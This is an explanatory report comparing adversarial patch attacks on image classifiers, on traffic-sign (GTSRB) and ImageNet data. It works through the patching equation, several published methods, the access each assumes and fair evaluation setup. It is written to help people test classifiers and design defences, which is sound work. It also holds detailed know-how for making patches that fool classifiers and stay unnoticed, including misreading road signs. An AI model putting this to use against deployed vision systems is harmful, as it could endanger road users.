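# Comparing adversarial patch attacks on GTSRB and ImageNet by success, appearance and cost

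## What adversarial patches are and what is being compared

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image, altered so that an image classifier mislabels the whole image even though the pixels outside the region are unchanged. Since 2017 researchers have published many methods of making these patches, often testing them on public collections of labelled images. This report compares attacks on two of these collections: GTSRB, a German benchmark of traffic signs, and ImageNet, a much broader set of photographs. One method may fool the classifier more often, another may produce patches that people are less likely to notice, and a third may need far less computing, so it is not obvious what would make one method the best.

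An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each label on a fixed list. These numbers add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The label with the highest number is the prediction, and researchers usually call that number the classifier's confidence. An ordinary classifier has to pick from its list, so one with 43 traffic-sign labels will assign one of them even to a photograph of a cat.

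An image classifier can give a wrong label with high confidence. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a banana on a table and fed the picture to VGG16, a widely used ImageNet classifier, which labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a printed sticker on the table and took another photograph, which VGG16 labelled "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Patches came after a form of attack that changes every pixel of the image by an amount too small to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the GoogLeNet classifier's label for an ImageNet picture without changing any pixel value by more than the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

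Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is that tiny changes add up. The simplest classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight and sums the products into a score. If each value is changed by a small amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the score rises by ε × w × n, where w is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ε of 0.007 raises the score by about 1,054 times the average weight size. Deep networks are more complicated, but the researchers argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to the same effect.

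A patch attack changes only a few of an image's pixels but can set them to any value, whereas a faint perturbation can change every pixel but only slightly. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) altered a clearly visible square of 42 by 42 pixels in images of 299 by 299, about 2% of the picture.

Patches are also better suited to attacks on real objects. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao et al., 2022) notes that an attacker can print a patch and stick it on an object but can't modify the background of a real scene, such as the sky.

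### The patching equation

Nearly all of this literature describes the act of placing a patch with one equation, though the letters vary:

`x' = (1 - m) * x + m * p`

Here `x` is the clean image and `x'` is the attacked one. The patch is `p`, drawn on a canvas as large as the image. The mask `m` has the same size too, and holds a 1 at every pixel that the patch covers and a 0 everywhere else. The star means multiplication pixel by pixel. An image of four grey pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, is enough to see it work:

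| Pixel | `x` | `m` | `p` | `(1 - m) * x` | `m * p` | `x'` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Only the third pixel changes, because the mask multiplies the values of `p` at the other three by zero. The patch area is the share of the image's pixels that the patch covers. It is a quarter here and usually a few per cent in practice. In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) describe a rectangular patch's mask by its position, width and height. These are often all that an attacker has to choose about `m`, and the rest of the work goes into `p`.

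Karmon and colleagues stress that the patch replaces the pixels it covers rather than adding to them, so the third pixel's old value, 0.6, is gone. A patch can therefore cause errors both by introducing a pattern that misleads the classifier and by hiding part of the picture. Hiding alone can cause errors, particularly if the patch covers what the classifier needs to recognise. A careful test therefore includes an occlusion control, a harmless patch of the same size in the same place. Brown and colleagues used a related control, an ordinary picture of a toaster, and found that their toaster patch had a far stronger effect.

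### Goals, reach and access

Here `f(x)` is the label the classifier gives to image `x`, `y` is the true label and `t` is a label the attacker chose beforehand. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definitions. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives the altered image `x'` any wrong label (`f(x') ≠ y`), while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the chosen label (`f(x') = t`). For the photograph of the banana, "slug" would count as a success for an untargeted attack but not for one that aims at "toaster".

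Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, provided that `t` is not the true label, so a set of patches always has an untargeted success rate at least as high as its targeted one. Karmon and colleagues put patches for 14 target labels on 100 ImageNet images not used to make the patches. The classifier stopped giving the original label in 78.9% of the attempts and gave the target label in 74.1%. When they also required at least 90% confidence in the target, the figure fell to 28.3%. A paper could report any of these figures as "the success rate", so a rate means little unless the paper also states the goal.

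Patches also differ in how many images they are meant for. An image-specific patch is made for one picture, often for one position in it, and can be brittle. When Karmon and colleagues shifted such a patch by one pixel, the classifier went back to the original label with high confidence. A universal patch has to work on many images, including ones the attacker has never seen. Brown and colleagues made theirs by searching for the pattern that gave the target label the highest average log-probability over random pictures, positions, sizes and rotations.

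More general patches tend to need more space. According to Karmon and colleagues, the patches of Brown and colleagues had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of the tested conditions, even with full access to the classifiers. Karmon and colleagues kept their own universal patches to about 2% of the image, but they made them for a single network and tested them in one corner of new images. Two papers can therefore use "universal" for quite different degrees of generality.

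The most useful information an attacker can get from the victim classifier (the one under attack) is its gradients. These measure how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower a label's score, so the attacker can improve a patch step by step instead of guessing.

- In a **white-box** attack, the attacker uses the victim's gradients throughout.
- In a **semi-white-box** attack, the attacker uses them only while training a generator, a second network that afterwards produces each patch in a single pass. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term, for faint perturbations.
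- In a **black-box** attack, the attacker never uses them. He or she may send the victim images and observe its answers, or make the patch on a different classifier and hope that it transfers.

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), draws slightly different lines between attacks, based on how much the attacker knows. It uses "gray-box" for everything between full and minimal knowledge, such as knowing a network's design but not its parameters. "Semi-white-box" refers to *when* the attacker has access, so it isn't another name for gray-box. NIST acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions. The main reason for studying them is to test a system against the worst case. A white-box method with a higher success rate than a black-box one is therefore not necessarily better, since its attacker knows more about the system.

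### Two tasks and three measures

GTSRB has 43 classes of road sign, and each picture shows a sign roughly in the middle. The version of ImageNet used in these studies has 1,000 classes of animals, objects and scenes, and the main object may appear anywhere in the photograph, alongside other objects. The consequences of an error are more obvious for signs. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, note that a vehicle reads signs by camera alone, so no other sensor can make up for an error. They also distinguish detection, which finds a sign in the camera's view, from classification, which names it, and GTSRB tests only classification.

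Methods can be compared on both tasks by success, appearance and cost. Success is how often the attack reaches its goal, usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds. Appearance is how noticeable the patch is, and cost is how much computing it takes to produce the patch.

How much a patch's appearance matters depends on the setting. Brown and colleagues observed that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that people who do see a patch may take it for art. On this view, a garish patch is good enough. Dutta and Zhang in effect counter that several defences find patches because they stand out, so a conspicuous patch may fail even when no person checks the input.

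Xiao and colleagues reported that their trained generator produced 1,000 altered images in less than 0.01 seconds, while a method that optimised each image separately took more than three hours. The first figure excludes the time spent training the generator, which matters less the more images the attacker wants.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared methods by success, appearance and cost on both GTSRB and ImageNet in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*. This report is about that form of comparison.

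A result on one of the datasets need not hold on the other. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, who also worked with both, remark that the centre of a GTSRB image approximately coincides with the sign. A patch in the centre therefore covers part of what the classifier has to read, whereas on ImageNet the same position may hold the object, part of it or only background. The lists of labels matter as well. An untargeted attack has 42 wrong labels to land on in one case and 999 in the other, and some of those 999 are near neighbours of the right one, such as two breeds of dog. (Road signs have near neighbours too: two speed limits may differ in a single digit.)

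There is some direct evidence that the mere presence of a patch affects accuracy differently on the two datasets. Liu and colleagues started from seed patches, ordinary pictures that their method then alters. Before any alteration, these patches lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on GTSRB and by 20 points on ImageNet. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different classifiers and different seed pictures (scrawls for the signs, fruit and baseballs for the photographs). Even so, a given drop in accuracy may not mean the same thing on both datasets.

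### Who needs such comparisons

Someone testing a classifier before deployment has limited time and wants the attacks most likely to expose a weakness. The failure of a weak attack is poor evidence that the classifier is safe. NIST describes a history of defences that looked sound against relatively weak attackers but failed against stronger ones, and cites one group of researchers who got around 13 published defences.

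Designers of defences depend on the same information when they choose what to test against. *PatchBlock* (2026) presents a lightweight defence for small devices and tests it on ImageNet classifiers against the patches of Brown and colleagues and of Karmon and colleagues. Against the Brown patches, the defence at best raised accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 77.9%. Both attacks were about eight years old by then, so a reader would want to know how they rank against newer methods before relying on the result.

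Certified defences avoid part of this problem because they rely on proof instead of tests. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models a patch much as the equation above does, but allows it to have any contents. For the images it certifies, the defence guarantees the label against every possible patch within the permitted size, including patches that no known method would produce. However, it doesn't certify every image. On ImageNet, with a patch size of 16 pixels, it reached 35.1% on the paper's measure of certified accuracy for images that already carry a patch. The remaining images have no such guarantee, and for them tests with actual attacks are still the main source of evidence.

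Anyone judging a claim of robustness or danger needs to know what the success rate was measured on. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reconstructed real scenes as 3D computer models and tested fixed patches in them from many viewpoints and distances. Patches that worked in the view they were made for often failed outside a narrow range around it.

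## How the compared methods produce a patch

Almost all of these methods score how well the attack is working, usually based on the probability that the victim classifier gives to some label, and improve that score in small steps by following its gradient. They differ mainly in what they adjust at each step. Some change the patch's pixels directly, and some train a network to generate patches. Others make limited changes to an existing picture, or search the output of an image generator for a natural-looking picture that fools the classifier. This choice largely determines how many images one patch will work on, how natural it can look and when the attacker has to do the computing.

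In the formulas below, `P(t | x')` is the probability that the victim gives label `t` to the attacked image `x'`. As before, `t` is the label the attacker wants, `y` is the true label and `p` is the patch. The letter `s` stands for a seed patch.

### Optimising the pixels directly

The oldest method in the comparisons is that of Brown and colleagues, which later papers often call the Google patch. In symbols, the average that their search maximises is

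`E[ log P(t | A(p, x, l, r)) ]`

The operator `A` rotates and scales the patch as `r` specifies and pastes it into image `x` at position `l`. `E` averages over random choices of `x`, `l` and `r`. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so each step draws a few combinations and changes the patch's pixels slightly to raise the target's probability.

The search ends with a universal patch because a pattern that works against only one background adds little to the average. The logarithm also helps, because raising the target's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 on one image adds 2.3 to that image's term, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.1. The search therefore gains more by raising the probability on images where the patch fails than on images where it already succeeds.

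Brown and colleagues extended the same idea to the classifier. They trained one patch against five ImageNet networks at once. For a black-box version, they trained the patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth.

This objective does not include appearance, and the patches are conspicuous. Brown and colleagues proposed an optional limit that keeps every pixel value within `ε` of a chosen starting picture. In their experiments, they used a looser variant that made the patch look more like a tie-dye peace sign. Several later methods build on the idea of keeping the patch close to a harmless-looking picture.

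Karmon and colleagues kept the direct search but changed what it maximises. Their method, LaVAN, uses the raw scores that a classifier computes before it converts them into probabilities. With `Z_t` for the target's raw score and `Z_y` for that of the label the classifier originally gave, the objective is

`Z_t(x') - Z_y(x')`

so each step pushes the image towards the target and away from the original label. At the start, this is almost the same as what Brown and colleagues do. The gradient of `log P(t | x')` raises `Z_t` with a weight of `1 - P(t | x')` and lowers every other score with a weight equal to that label's probability. If the classifier begins almost certain of the original label, both weights that matter are close to 1. However, once the target's probability reaches 0.9, the upward weight has shrunk to 0.1, while in LaVAN's objective it is still 1. Karmon and colleagues report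 that using the raw scores speeds up convergence. (Their pseudocode has a minus sign in the update where the objective needs a plus, so anyone reimplementing the attack should follow the equation.)

LaVAN comes in two versions, and papers that compare against it don't always specify which. The first optimises a patch for a single image and position, stopping when the target class reaches a set confidence or after 10,000 steps. It has to be run again for every new image. The second draws a random image from a set of 100 and a random position at every step, which makes the patch universal, so it can be applied to new images without further optimisation.

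Karmon and colleagues also ran each version with and without a limit on pixel values. Without the limit, values can go beyond the range between black and white, so no image file could store the result. The universal patches produced the target label in 89% of attempts without the limit, compared with the 74.1% given earlier for the normal range. Only the 74.1% is comparable with methods that produce real images.

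The two groups disagree about why such patches work. Brown and colleagues think that the classifier has learned to report the most salient item in a picture, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by calculating which pixels would have to change to restore the original label. Many of the changes fell outside the patch, and in some cases hardly any were inside it. They show too few examples to settle the matter, but the results are a reason not to assume that a successful patch must draw the classifier's attention.

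### Training a generator

A generator-based method adjusts the weights of a network instead of the pixels of one patch.

The perceptual-sensitive GAN, or PS-GAN, of Liu and colleagues is the origin of much of this work. A GAN (generative adversarial network) trains two networks against each other: a generator `G` that makes images and a discriminator `D` that tries to tell them from real ones. Here the generator turns a seed patch into an adversarial patch, and the discriminator tries to tell patched images from clean ones. The training objective is

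`min over G, max over D: L_GAN + λ L_patch + γ L_adv`

- `L_GAN` is high when the discriminator tells the two sorts of image apart. The generator lowers it by making patched images look like clean ones.
- `L_patch` is the average distance between the generated patch and its seed, `||G(s) - s||`. It keeps a scrawl looking like the same scrawl.
- `L_adv` is the average of `log P(y | x')`, the log-probability that the victim still gives the true label. Lowering it makes the attack stronger.

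The weights `λ` and `γ` balance the terms of PS-GAN's objective. A larger `λ` keeps the patch closer to its seed but leaves less room for a pattern that fools the victim model, so the attack's success and visibility depend on the weights chosen. The objective contains no target label, so the attack is untargeted, although Kazoom and colleagues list it as targeted.

The generator is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image into a compact code and then expands the code back into an image, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. This design suits tasks where the output should look much like the input. In each training step, Liu and colleagues paste every seed patch in a batch onto every image in the batch, which gives 4,096 combinations at their batch size of 64.

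PS-GAN chooses the patch's position with Grad-CAM, a map of the image regions that most influenced a classifier's decision. The calculation uses the feature maps of a late layer, which are coarse grids that record where the layer responded to particular patterns. For each feature map `A_k`, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of a label's score over all the cells to get a weight `α_k`. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

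`map = ReLU( Σ α_k A_k )`

Liu and colleagues compute this map on a separate VGG16 network, so placing the patch doesn't require access to the victim model. To check that the map finds good positions, they trained the attack at 64 fixed positions and measured how much distortion each needed to reach 50% success. The positions that needed the least distortion matched the bright areas of the map. This supports using the map to place the patch, though they show the match for only one map and judge it by eye.

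The most influential region of a traffic sign image is usually on the sign itself, so a PS-GAN patch covers part of the sign. Karmon and colleagues placed their single-image patches near the corners to avoid covering the main object. This difference in placement may partly explain any difference in success between the two methods.

It's less clear how far PS-GAN adapts a patch to each image. Liu and colleagues write that the generator takes both the seed and the image under attack, but in their equations and pseudocode it takes only the seed. If the equations are right, one seed produces essentially the same patch for every image, and only the position changes. Training with the discriminator could then make the patch blend in with typical images, but not with the specific image under attack.

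*Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (GDPA; Li and Ji, 2021) feeds the image into the generator, which encodes it and passes the code to two small networks. One outputs the patch's pattern and the other its coordinates. A patch normally moves in whole-pixel steps, which give no useful gradient. GDPA therefore interpolates between neighbouring pixels, so that the patch can move by a fraction of a pixel and training can adjust position and pattern together. At a patch area of 1%, untargeted attacks on ImageNet succeeded about 4.7 percentage points more often with learned positions than with random ones.

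For an untargeted attack, GDPA's training maximises the cross-entropy of the true label, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. For a targeted attack, it minimises the cross-entropy of the target label. Neither objective includes a term for appearance. GDPA instead has a visibility setting `α`, between 0 and 1, that lets the mask in the patching equation blend the patch with the original image. For example, if a pixel has an original value of 0.6 and a patch value of 0.1, `α = 1` replaces the original value with 0.1. At `α = 0.4`, the result is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so much of the original picture shows through. GDPA's success rate and appearance therefore depend on `α`, as PS-GAN's depend on `λ`. Dutta and Zhang used `α = 0.4` when they compared GDPA with their own method.

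Li and Ji report results on "Traffic Sign" as well as ImageNet, but the signs come from 16 classes of LISA, an American collection, so their results are not direct evidence about GTSRB.

The generator that Kazoom and colleagues published in 2025 is a close descendant of PS-GAN. It has the same U-Net design, starts from a seed patch and uses Grad-CAM for placement. The loss is

`L_adv + λ_patch L_patch + λ_perc L_perc`

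where `L_adv` is now `-log P(t | x')`, which makes the attack targeted. `L_patch` is again the distance from the seed in pixel values. The new term, `L_perc`, measures the distance between the features that a fixed VGG16 network extracts from the generated patch and from the seed. Two pictures can differ in many pixels and still have similar features, for instance if one is slightly shifted, so this term is meant to preserve what the patch seems to depict.

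Although the title calls the method a conditional GAN, the loss and pseudocode contain no discriminator. The text describes a generator that takes the real image and the target label as input, but in the pseudocode it takes only the seed. The target affects the generator only through the loss, which implies that an attacker needs to train a new generator for each target label.

What the attacker has to know matters more for any comparison. Kazoom and colleagues call the attack black-box, and they do compute the Grad-CAM map on a substitute network, a ResNet-50. But `L_adv` depends on a classifier's probability for the target, and the generator is trained by gradient descent. If the gradient comes from the victim, the attack is semi-white-box. If it comes from the substitute, the attack relies on transfer. If the attacker estimates it from the victim's outputs, the number of queries becomes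 part of the cost. Kazoom and colleagues don't explain which gradient they used, so I would not put much weight on the label "black-box" here.

Their test of the loss terms is also puzzling. Training with `L_adv` alone gave success rates of about 75%, while adding both appearance terms raised them to between 97.9% and 99.99%, depending on placement. The appearance terms don't let the generator produce any patch that it couldn't produce without them, so if the figures are right, the terms must have made training more stable.

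Some attacks don't use gradients. PatchAttack, which Kazoom and colleagues include in their comparison, uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward. According to *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), which introduces a dataset of patches for robustness tests, PatchAttack chooses both the position and the texture of the patch in a black-box setting. Attacks that use a generator can still be computationally demanding. *ImageNet-Patch* also lists a method by Bai and colleagues that trains generators and discriminators on a single image, which Dutta and Zhang describe as computationally demanding.

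### Making limited changes to an existing picture

Another way to control a patch's appearance is to start from a picture that already looks right and limit how much the attack can change it.

Masked projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the pixels of the image under attack, but only inside the patch region. PGD is a standard way of making faint perturbations. It takes a small step along the gradient, moves any pixel value that has changed by more than a set limit back to that limit, and repeats. Dutta and Zhang use the masked version as a baseline with a limit of 16/255, so no colour value can change by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

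The attacker can now make only small changes within a small region. By the rough linear estimate from the introduction, changing each of the 21,168 colour values in a patch of 84 by 84 pixels by 16/255 moves the score by about 1,328 times the average weight. That is slightly more than the 1,054 for a perturbation of 0.007 across a whole image of 224 by 224 pixels. An unrestricted patch of the same size could change each value by up to 1, almost 16 times as much. Real networks aren't linear, but the estimate shows why masked PGD can work and why it has a smaller margin than LaVAN.

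*Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (Wang and Wang, 2023) introduces VRAP, which starts from a different picture, such as a logo or a scrawl, and keeps every pixel of the patch within `ε` of it, much like the optional limit of Brown and colleagues. People can see the patch, but it looks like an ordinary sticker. Masked PGD is instead designed to hide the patch.

VRAP is untargeted and makes a patch for one image at a time. It differs from the Google patch in how it deals with position. Brown and colleagues average over positions, whereas VRAP looks for the nearby position where the patch currently works worst and improves it there:

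`max over p, min over nearby positions: J(x', y)`

Here `J` is the victim's loss on the true label, so a high value means the attack is working. Checking every nearby position would be slow, so by default VRAP tries five positions along each axis and combines the worst from each. This takes nine distinct checks instead of the 25 in the full grid, but the combination may not be the worst position overall.

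The full objective has two more parts, meant to keep the patch effective after printing. One allows for small shifts in brightness. The other is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is supposed to keep the patch smooth. However, the published formula adds this sum to a quantity that the attack maximises, which would reward rough patches, so the sum should be subtracted instead.

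#### The invisible patch of Dutta and Zhang

IAP also starts with the image's own pixels but sets no fixed limit on how far they can change. Dutta and Zhang, who developed it, argue that a targeted attack needs large changes and that the attacker should put these where people are least likely to see them. IAP applies this idea to the patch's position, the loss and the update.

To choose a position, it gives each possible window a score:

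`score = Σ ( J_y / Sens )`

The sum runs over the pixels in the window. `J_y` is the Grad-CAM value for the true label, which measures how much the model relies on that spot. `Sens` estimates how easily a person would notice a change there. It is approximately `1/σ`, where `σ` is based on how much the neighbouring pixels vary (a small constant prevents division by zero). Suppose one spot has a Grad-CAM value of 0.8 but lies on a smooth surface, with `σ = 0.05`. Its contribution is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. A spot in thick fur might have a Grad-CAM value of only 0.4 but a `σ` of 0.3, which gives 0.12. IAP would select the fur, although the model relies on it less.

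Dutta and Zhang find `σ` by measuring variation along the horizontal and vertical axes and taking the smaller value. A straight vertical edge varies a lot from left to right but hardly at all from top to bottom, so it counts as smooth. This keeps patches away from clean edges, where people notice changes easily. Traffic signs consist largely of flat colours and clean edges, so they probably offer fewer good places to hide a patch than ImageNet photographs. Dutta and Zhang's main experiments cover ImageNet and faces, not GTSRB.

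Once IAP has a position, it minimises

`w1 CE(t) - w2 CE(y) + w3 D`

where `CE` is the cross-entropy of a label. The first two terms push towards the target and away from the true label, as in LaVAN. The perceptual penalty `D` is the average of `Sens × |x - x'|` over the patch. With the values above, a change of 0.1 costs about 2 on the smooth surface and 0.33 in the fur, so the same change is six times as expensive where people would see it more easily.

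The last element is the colour update. An ordinary attack changes red, green and blue independently, which can leave coloured speckles. IAP averages the gradient over the three channels to get a single value `g` for each pixel, and then applies

`p_new = p - η × g × (p / Sens)`

with `η` as the step size. Dutta and Zhang say that this changes each channel by the same amount. As printed, it multiplies each channel by the same factor, because the change is proportional to `p`. An orange pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 might become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15, a darker version of the same orange. Subtracting 0.2 from each channel would give 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which has the same hue but is more saturated. The printed rule also means that a channel at zero can never change, so pure black stays black.

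These restrictions make IAP's patches hard to see, but for each new image the attacker has to compute the maps, search for a position and optimise the pixels, for up to 1,000 steps per attempt. Dutta and Zhang acknowledge that because the update treats each pixel separately, a pixel may end up unnaturally bright or dark beside its neighbours.

### Searching among natural-looking images

The methods above measure how much a patch differs from a reference picture. With a natural-image prior, the attacker instead takes a generator trained to produce realistic pictures and searches its outputs for one that fools the classifier.

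In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues (2022) trained a GAN on 945 photographs of flowers. Its generator turns a list of 128 random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture of a flower. The attack keeps the generator fixed and adjusts only the code. At each step it pastes the flower onto a batch of images, calculates the loss and changes the code to raise the target's probability and lower the true label's. If a flower fools the classifier on enough of the batch, the attack tests it on further images. If the search fails, the attack starts again from a new random code.

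A colour patch of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so a search over 128 numbers is far more restricted than LaVAN's. It can't produce arbitrary noise, which keeps the patches looking like flowers, but Doan and colleagues say that natural-looking patches need to cover roughly 10% of the image or more. When they also let the attack change the generator's weights, patches covering only 2% were enough, but these no longer looked natural.

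TnT patches are universal and can be targeted or untargeted. TnT is one of the few methods here with results on both ImageNet and GTSRB classifiers, but its GTSRB result covers only untargeted attacks. Doan and colleagues concede that a realistic flower can look out of place, which similarity to real flowers doesn't measure.

More recent work replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps. *Diff-NAT* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates pictures from text. The method starts with a request for a high-quality image of a dog. It then alternates between changing the numerical representation of the word "dog", which can shift the subject towards other animals or objects, and changing the random starting point, which alters the details of the picture.

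Yan and colleagues argue that earlier natural-looking attacks were weak because they fixed a style, a reference picture or a single kind of object in advance. TnT's flowers are an example of the last. Letting the subject change gives the search more pictures to choose from. Their argument is plausible because the best patch in a larger set is at least as strong as the best in any subset, though the search still has to find it.

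*AdvDenoise* (Li, Wang and Li, 2024) uses diffusion to generate a series of variants from a patch that already works. It adds noise to the patch, then removes the noise under the guidance of the attack's gradient. The method relies on Li, Wang and Li's observation that other effective patches tend to lie close to one that works. It saves effort for an attacker who wants many patches but requires a working patch to start from.

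Both diffusion papers test their attacks on object detectors, not image classifiers. Yan and colleagues attack person detectors, and Li and colleagues attack vehicle detectors in a driving simulator. Diff-NAT's objective is therefore to lower the detector's confidence that a person is present. It succeeds when the detector misses someone, and doesn't need to cause a wrong label. An attacker could replace this objective with a classifier's loss, but the published results don't show how well that would work on GTSRB or ImageNet.

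### The methods side by side

The table describes each method according to its equations. "Per image" means the attacker must repeat the main computation for every new image.

| Method | Reach of one patch | Goal | Access | Limit on appearance | Where the computing goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google patch | Universal | Targeted | White-box, or black-box by transfer | None, or closeness to a chosen picture | Once per patch |
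| LaVAN, universal version | Universal | Targeted | White-box | None | Once per patch |
| LaVAN, single-image version | Image-specific | Targeted | White-box | None | Per image |
| PS-GAN | Shared pattern, position chosen per image | Untargeted | Semi-white-box | Closeness to seed, plus discriminator | Training, then one pass and a Grad-CAM map |
| GDPA | Image-specific | Either | Semi-white-box | Blending setting `α` | Training, then one pass |
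| Generator of Kazoom and colleagues | Shared pattern, position chosen per image | Targeted | Described as black-box; source of gradients unclear | Closeness to seed in pixels and features | Training for each target, then one pass and a Grad-CAM map |
| Masked PGD | Image-specific | Targeted in Dutta and Zhang's tests | White-box | Fixed limit on change to the image's own pixels | Per image |
| VRAP | Image-specific | Untargeted | White-box | Fixed limit on distance from an ordinary picture | Per image, including position checks |
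| IAP | Image-specific | Targeted | White-box | Perceptual penalty and colour-preserving update | Per image, with much of it spent on placement |
| TnT | Universal | Either | White-box, or black-box by transfer | Must be an output of the flower GAN | Training the GAN, then a search per patch |
| Diff-NAT (detectors only) | Universal | Missed detection | White-box | Must be an output of Stable Diffusion | A search per patch |
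| AdvDenoise (detectors only) | Universal | Missed or wrong detection | White-box | Stays near an existing patch | Making the first patch, then variants |

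## Setting up equal conditions on GTSRB and ImageNet

A method's success rate depends partly on the test images, the victim classifier, the patch's size and position, and the effort the attacker puts into searching and adjusting settings. Researchers comparing methods have to fix these conditions beforehand and apply them to every method. Otherwise one method may have a higher success rate simply because it used a larger patch or attacked a weaker classifier.

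### GTSRB's images

Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012) built GTSRB from about ten hours of daytime video, recorded from a car on German roads. The camera captured each sign many times as the car approached, producing a series of images called a track. They discarded tracks with fewer than 30 images and classes with fewer than nine tracks, then took 30 evenly spaced images from each remaining track. This left 51,840 images in 43 classes, which works out at 1,728 physical signs.

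The official GTSRB test set has 12,630 images but shows only 421 signs, with thirty views of each. Results on views of the same sign aren't independent, so a success rate measured on this set is less precise than one measured on 12,630 different signs.

Stallkamp and colleagues split the data at random but by whole tracks, so all the images of a sign are in the same set. Shuffling the individual images and setting 20% aside for testing loses this separation. The chance that none of the other 29 images in a test image's track are in the training set is 0.2 to the power of 29, practically zero. The classifier can then learn to recognise particular signs by their backgrounds or scratches, and its test accuracy will overstate how well it would do on new signs. The test will also overstate the success of a universal patch made on the training images, because the patch is tested on the same signs.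 Stallkamp and colleagues raise this doubt about a Spanish collection of about 36,000 images, whose random split preserved only the proportions of the classes.

Anyone who sets aside part of the training set for validation also needs to keep the images from each track together. The file names make this easy. According to a copy of the dataset notes at BYU-Idaho, a US university, each training file's name starts with a track number, which identifies one physical sign within its class. The test files have no track number because the organisers shuffled them so that competitors couldn't infer one label from another.

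#### Two training sets

Papers give different sizes for the GTSRB training set because GTSRB began as a competition in two stages. For the online stage in January 2011, the organisers used about half of the images for training and a quarter for testing. In July they merged these two sets and announced on the competition's website, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, that the result was the official training set. The merge increased the training set from 26,640 images to 39,209. The last quarter of the images became the final test set.

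Both versions are still in circulation. Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models, has one copy with 26,640 training images and another with 39,209. The widely used programming library PyTorch probably helps keep the smaller one in use. Its *Source code for torchvision.datasets.gtsrb* downloads a test file with "Final" in its name and a training file without it, which suggests that the library pairs the original training set with the final test set.

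The figure "about 39,000" can also mislead, because papers use it for two different sets of images. Kazoom and colleagues use it for the merged training set. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives 39,270 as the size of the whole dataset, which is the smaller training set plus the test set.

The 12,630 test images are the same with either training set, so the choice affects only the victim. The merged set has more training data, which usually makes a better classifier. However, the smaller set leaves 12,569 labelled images that are not used to train the victim and share no signs with the test set, so they are well suited to making and tuning patches.

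#### Sizes and class frequencies

Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Dataset*, the official description of GTSRB, gives image sizes from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels, with a border of at least 5 pixels around each sign. Stallkamp and colleagues give 15 by 15 as the size of the smallest *sign*, so the smallest image with its border is probably about 25 by 25. Some signs are off-centre because they were near the edge of the camera's view.

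Classifiers need a fixed input size, so researchers resize the images, often to 32 by 32 pixels for older networks and 224 by 224 for newer ones. Enlarging an image adds no detail to the sign, but it gives the attacker more pixels to change. Suppose a researcher enlarges a 25 by 25 image to 224 by 224 and then pastes on a 32 by 32 patch. The attacker can set each of the patch's 1,024 pixels separately, in an area where the camera recorded about 13. No real sticker could have put that much detail into the original picture. Enlarging images is acceptable in a digital test, but every method should be tested at the same image size, and papers should state whether the patch was applied before or after resizing.

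The classes are also uneven in size. Of the 2,000 test images that Saxena and colleagues drew at random, 651 showed speed limits. A success rate over a random sample therefore depends heavily on how easily an attack turns one speed limit into another. Drawing the same number of images from each class avoids this, but the result no longer reflects how often each sign occurs on the road. Equal numbers per class still seem better for comparing methods, because a method that works only on common signs would otherwise look stronger than it is.

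### ImageNet's images

Patch studies usually test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, an average of 50 per class. *ImageNet-Patch* uses a fixed set of 5,000, the same ones as the robustness benchmark RobustBench, and makes its patches using images from the other 45,000. Because the set is fixed, later papers can use the same images.

Most ImageNet classifiers take a square image of 224 by 224 pixels. A common procedure is to shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then crop the square from the middle, which keeps about 57% of a 500 by 375 pixel photograph. Squeezing the whole photograph into the square keeps everything but distorts shapes. Either procedure works if all methods use the same one, but the patch should be added last, because cropping afterwards may cut off part of it and will change its share of the image.

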